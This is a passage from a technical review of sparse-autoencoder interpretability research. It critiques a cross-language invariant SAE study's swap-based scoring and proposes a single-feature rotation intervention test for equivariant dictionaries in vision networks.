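Among methods tested by intervention, the one most similar to an equivariant SAE comes from work on translation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) trained SAEs on five language models that solved the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Its geometry-invariant SAE is a TopK SAE with an additional loss that encourages similar codes for the same problem and different codes for different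 problems. Erdogan and Lucic's latent-invariance loss is stricter because it requires equal codes.

Translation is only loosely a group action. It has no unique result, because a sentence usually has several correct translations, and no reliable inverse, because translating a sentence into French and back may not return the original. One could fix one version of each problem in each language and let a group permute the six versions, but that group wouldn't act on any other text. The models also wrote their own solutions in each language, and these differ in wording and length. The training loss treats any two words from solutions to the same problem as a matching pair, even within one language, so a latent that only identifies the problem would satisfy it.

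To test whether a latent plays the same role in two languages, Bogdanov and Huang took the latents that were active in both, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and ran the rest of the network. If the latents are interchangeable, the next-word prediction should barely change. They measured the change in the predicted probabilities, subtracted the change caused by swaps within one language, and divided the result by the number of latents swapped.

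The additional loss made the codes more similar across languages in nearly every layer, but it didn't always make the latents more interchangeable:

| Model | Latents shared between languages in an ordinary SAE | Layers where the additional loss reduced disruption per swapped latent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15% in earlier layers, 50–62% in later ones | 25 of 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
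| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Results for the fifth model, Phi-3-mini, were mixed. In most comparisons, swapping in values from the same problem disrupted the output less than swapping in values from a different problem or random values, so the test measures something about content.

However, the score can improve even when the swap disrupts the network more, because it divides the change by the number of latents swapped. For example, if swapping 20 latents causes a change of 1.0, and after retraining, swapping 40 latents causes a change of 1.5, the change per latent falls from 0.05 to 0.0375. The additional loss did increase the number of shared latents in the Qwen models, so part of their improvement could come from this division. Latents that the network doesn't use would also look perfectly interchangeable.

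The negative result is more informative for symmetry-aware dictionaries. In Gemma, training made the codes much more similar, but it also made the swaps more disruptive per latent. An SAE can therefore become more invariant without its latents better describing what the network uses.

### The missing experiment

Gorton reports neither an analysis of the weights nor an intervention. Erdogan and Lucic come a little closer to answering this question by putting the SAEs' reconstructions back into the network and measuring the error in its final output. In the two small networks that reproduce images of shapes, equivariant SAEs tended to cause less error than the alternatives with equally few latents. This tests whether a reconstruction preserves the information that later layers use, but not whether those layers treat a rotated dictionary vector as a rotated feature.

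A direct test would rotate one feature inside the network. For an image $x$ in which latent $i$ has the value $z_i$, replace the activation vector $h(x)$ with

$$h' = h(x) + z_i\,\big(\rho(g)D_i - D_i\big).$$

This removes the feature in its original orientation, adds it in the new one, and leaves everything else alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Then run the remaining layers, written as $F$, and compare the output with the output for an image $x'$ in which only that feature has been transformed. A suitable score is

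$$1 - \frac{\lVert F(h') - F(h(x'))\rVert^2}{\lVert F(h(x)) - F(h(x'))\rVert^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the intervention has exactly the same effect as transforming the feature in the image, and 0 if it is no better than doing nothing. With a group crosscoder, one would replace the block $D_i^{(e)}$ with $D_i^{(g)}$ and would not need a matrix.

The test has to transform a single feature. If we apply $\rho(g)$ to every dictionary vector, the bias and the reconstruction error, the new activation vector is $\rho(g)h(x)$, which doesn't depend on the dictionary. Lenc and Vedaldi already tested whole layers of AlexNet in this way.

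The test also needs a network whose output depends on orientation. A galaxy classifier should give the same output at every orientation, so an intervention that had no effect on the network would look like a success. The small shape networks are better suited because their output is an image. However, rotating the whole image also moves each shape to another quadrant, and $\rho(g)$ includes that move. The test would therefore need images with an empty quadrant for the shape to move into, and the network would need to have been trained on such images.

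InceptionV1 would allow a more specific prediction. If a dictionary for the layer before mixed3b contains a latent for an early curve, rotating that latent and the positions where it is active by 90 degrees should shift activity in mixed3b from one curve detector to another. A version of this test uses the weights and doesn't require running the network on any images. Let $D_i$ be the dictionary vector of the early curve and $w_b$ the weights into a curve detector $b$ in the next layer. The rule from the circuits predicts that $w_{gb}\cdot\rho(g)D_i$ equals $w_b\cdot D_i$, again after turning the weight grid.

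A failed intervention could mean that the network treats the copies differently, or that the fitted matrix is inaccurate. An ordinary SAE could help distinguish these explanations, because it often has a separate latent for the feature in its new orientation. If inserting that latent's dictionary vector produces the expected output and inserting $\rho(g)D_i$ doesn't, the matrix is probably inaccurate. Inserting a random vector of the same length, or the feature rotated by the wrong angle, would show how much of the effect depends on the particular transformation.
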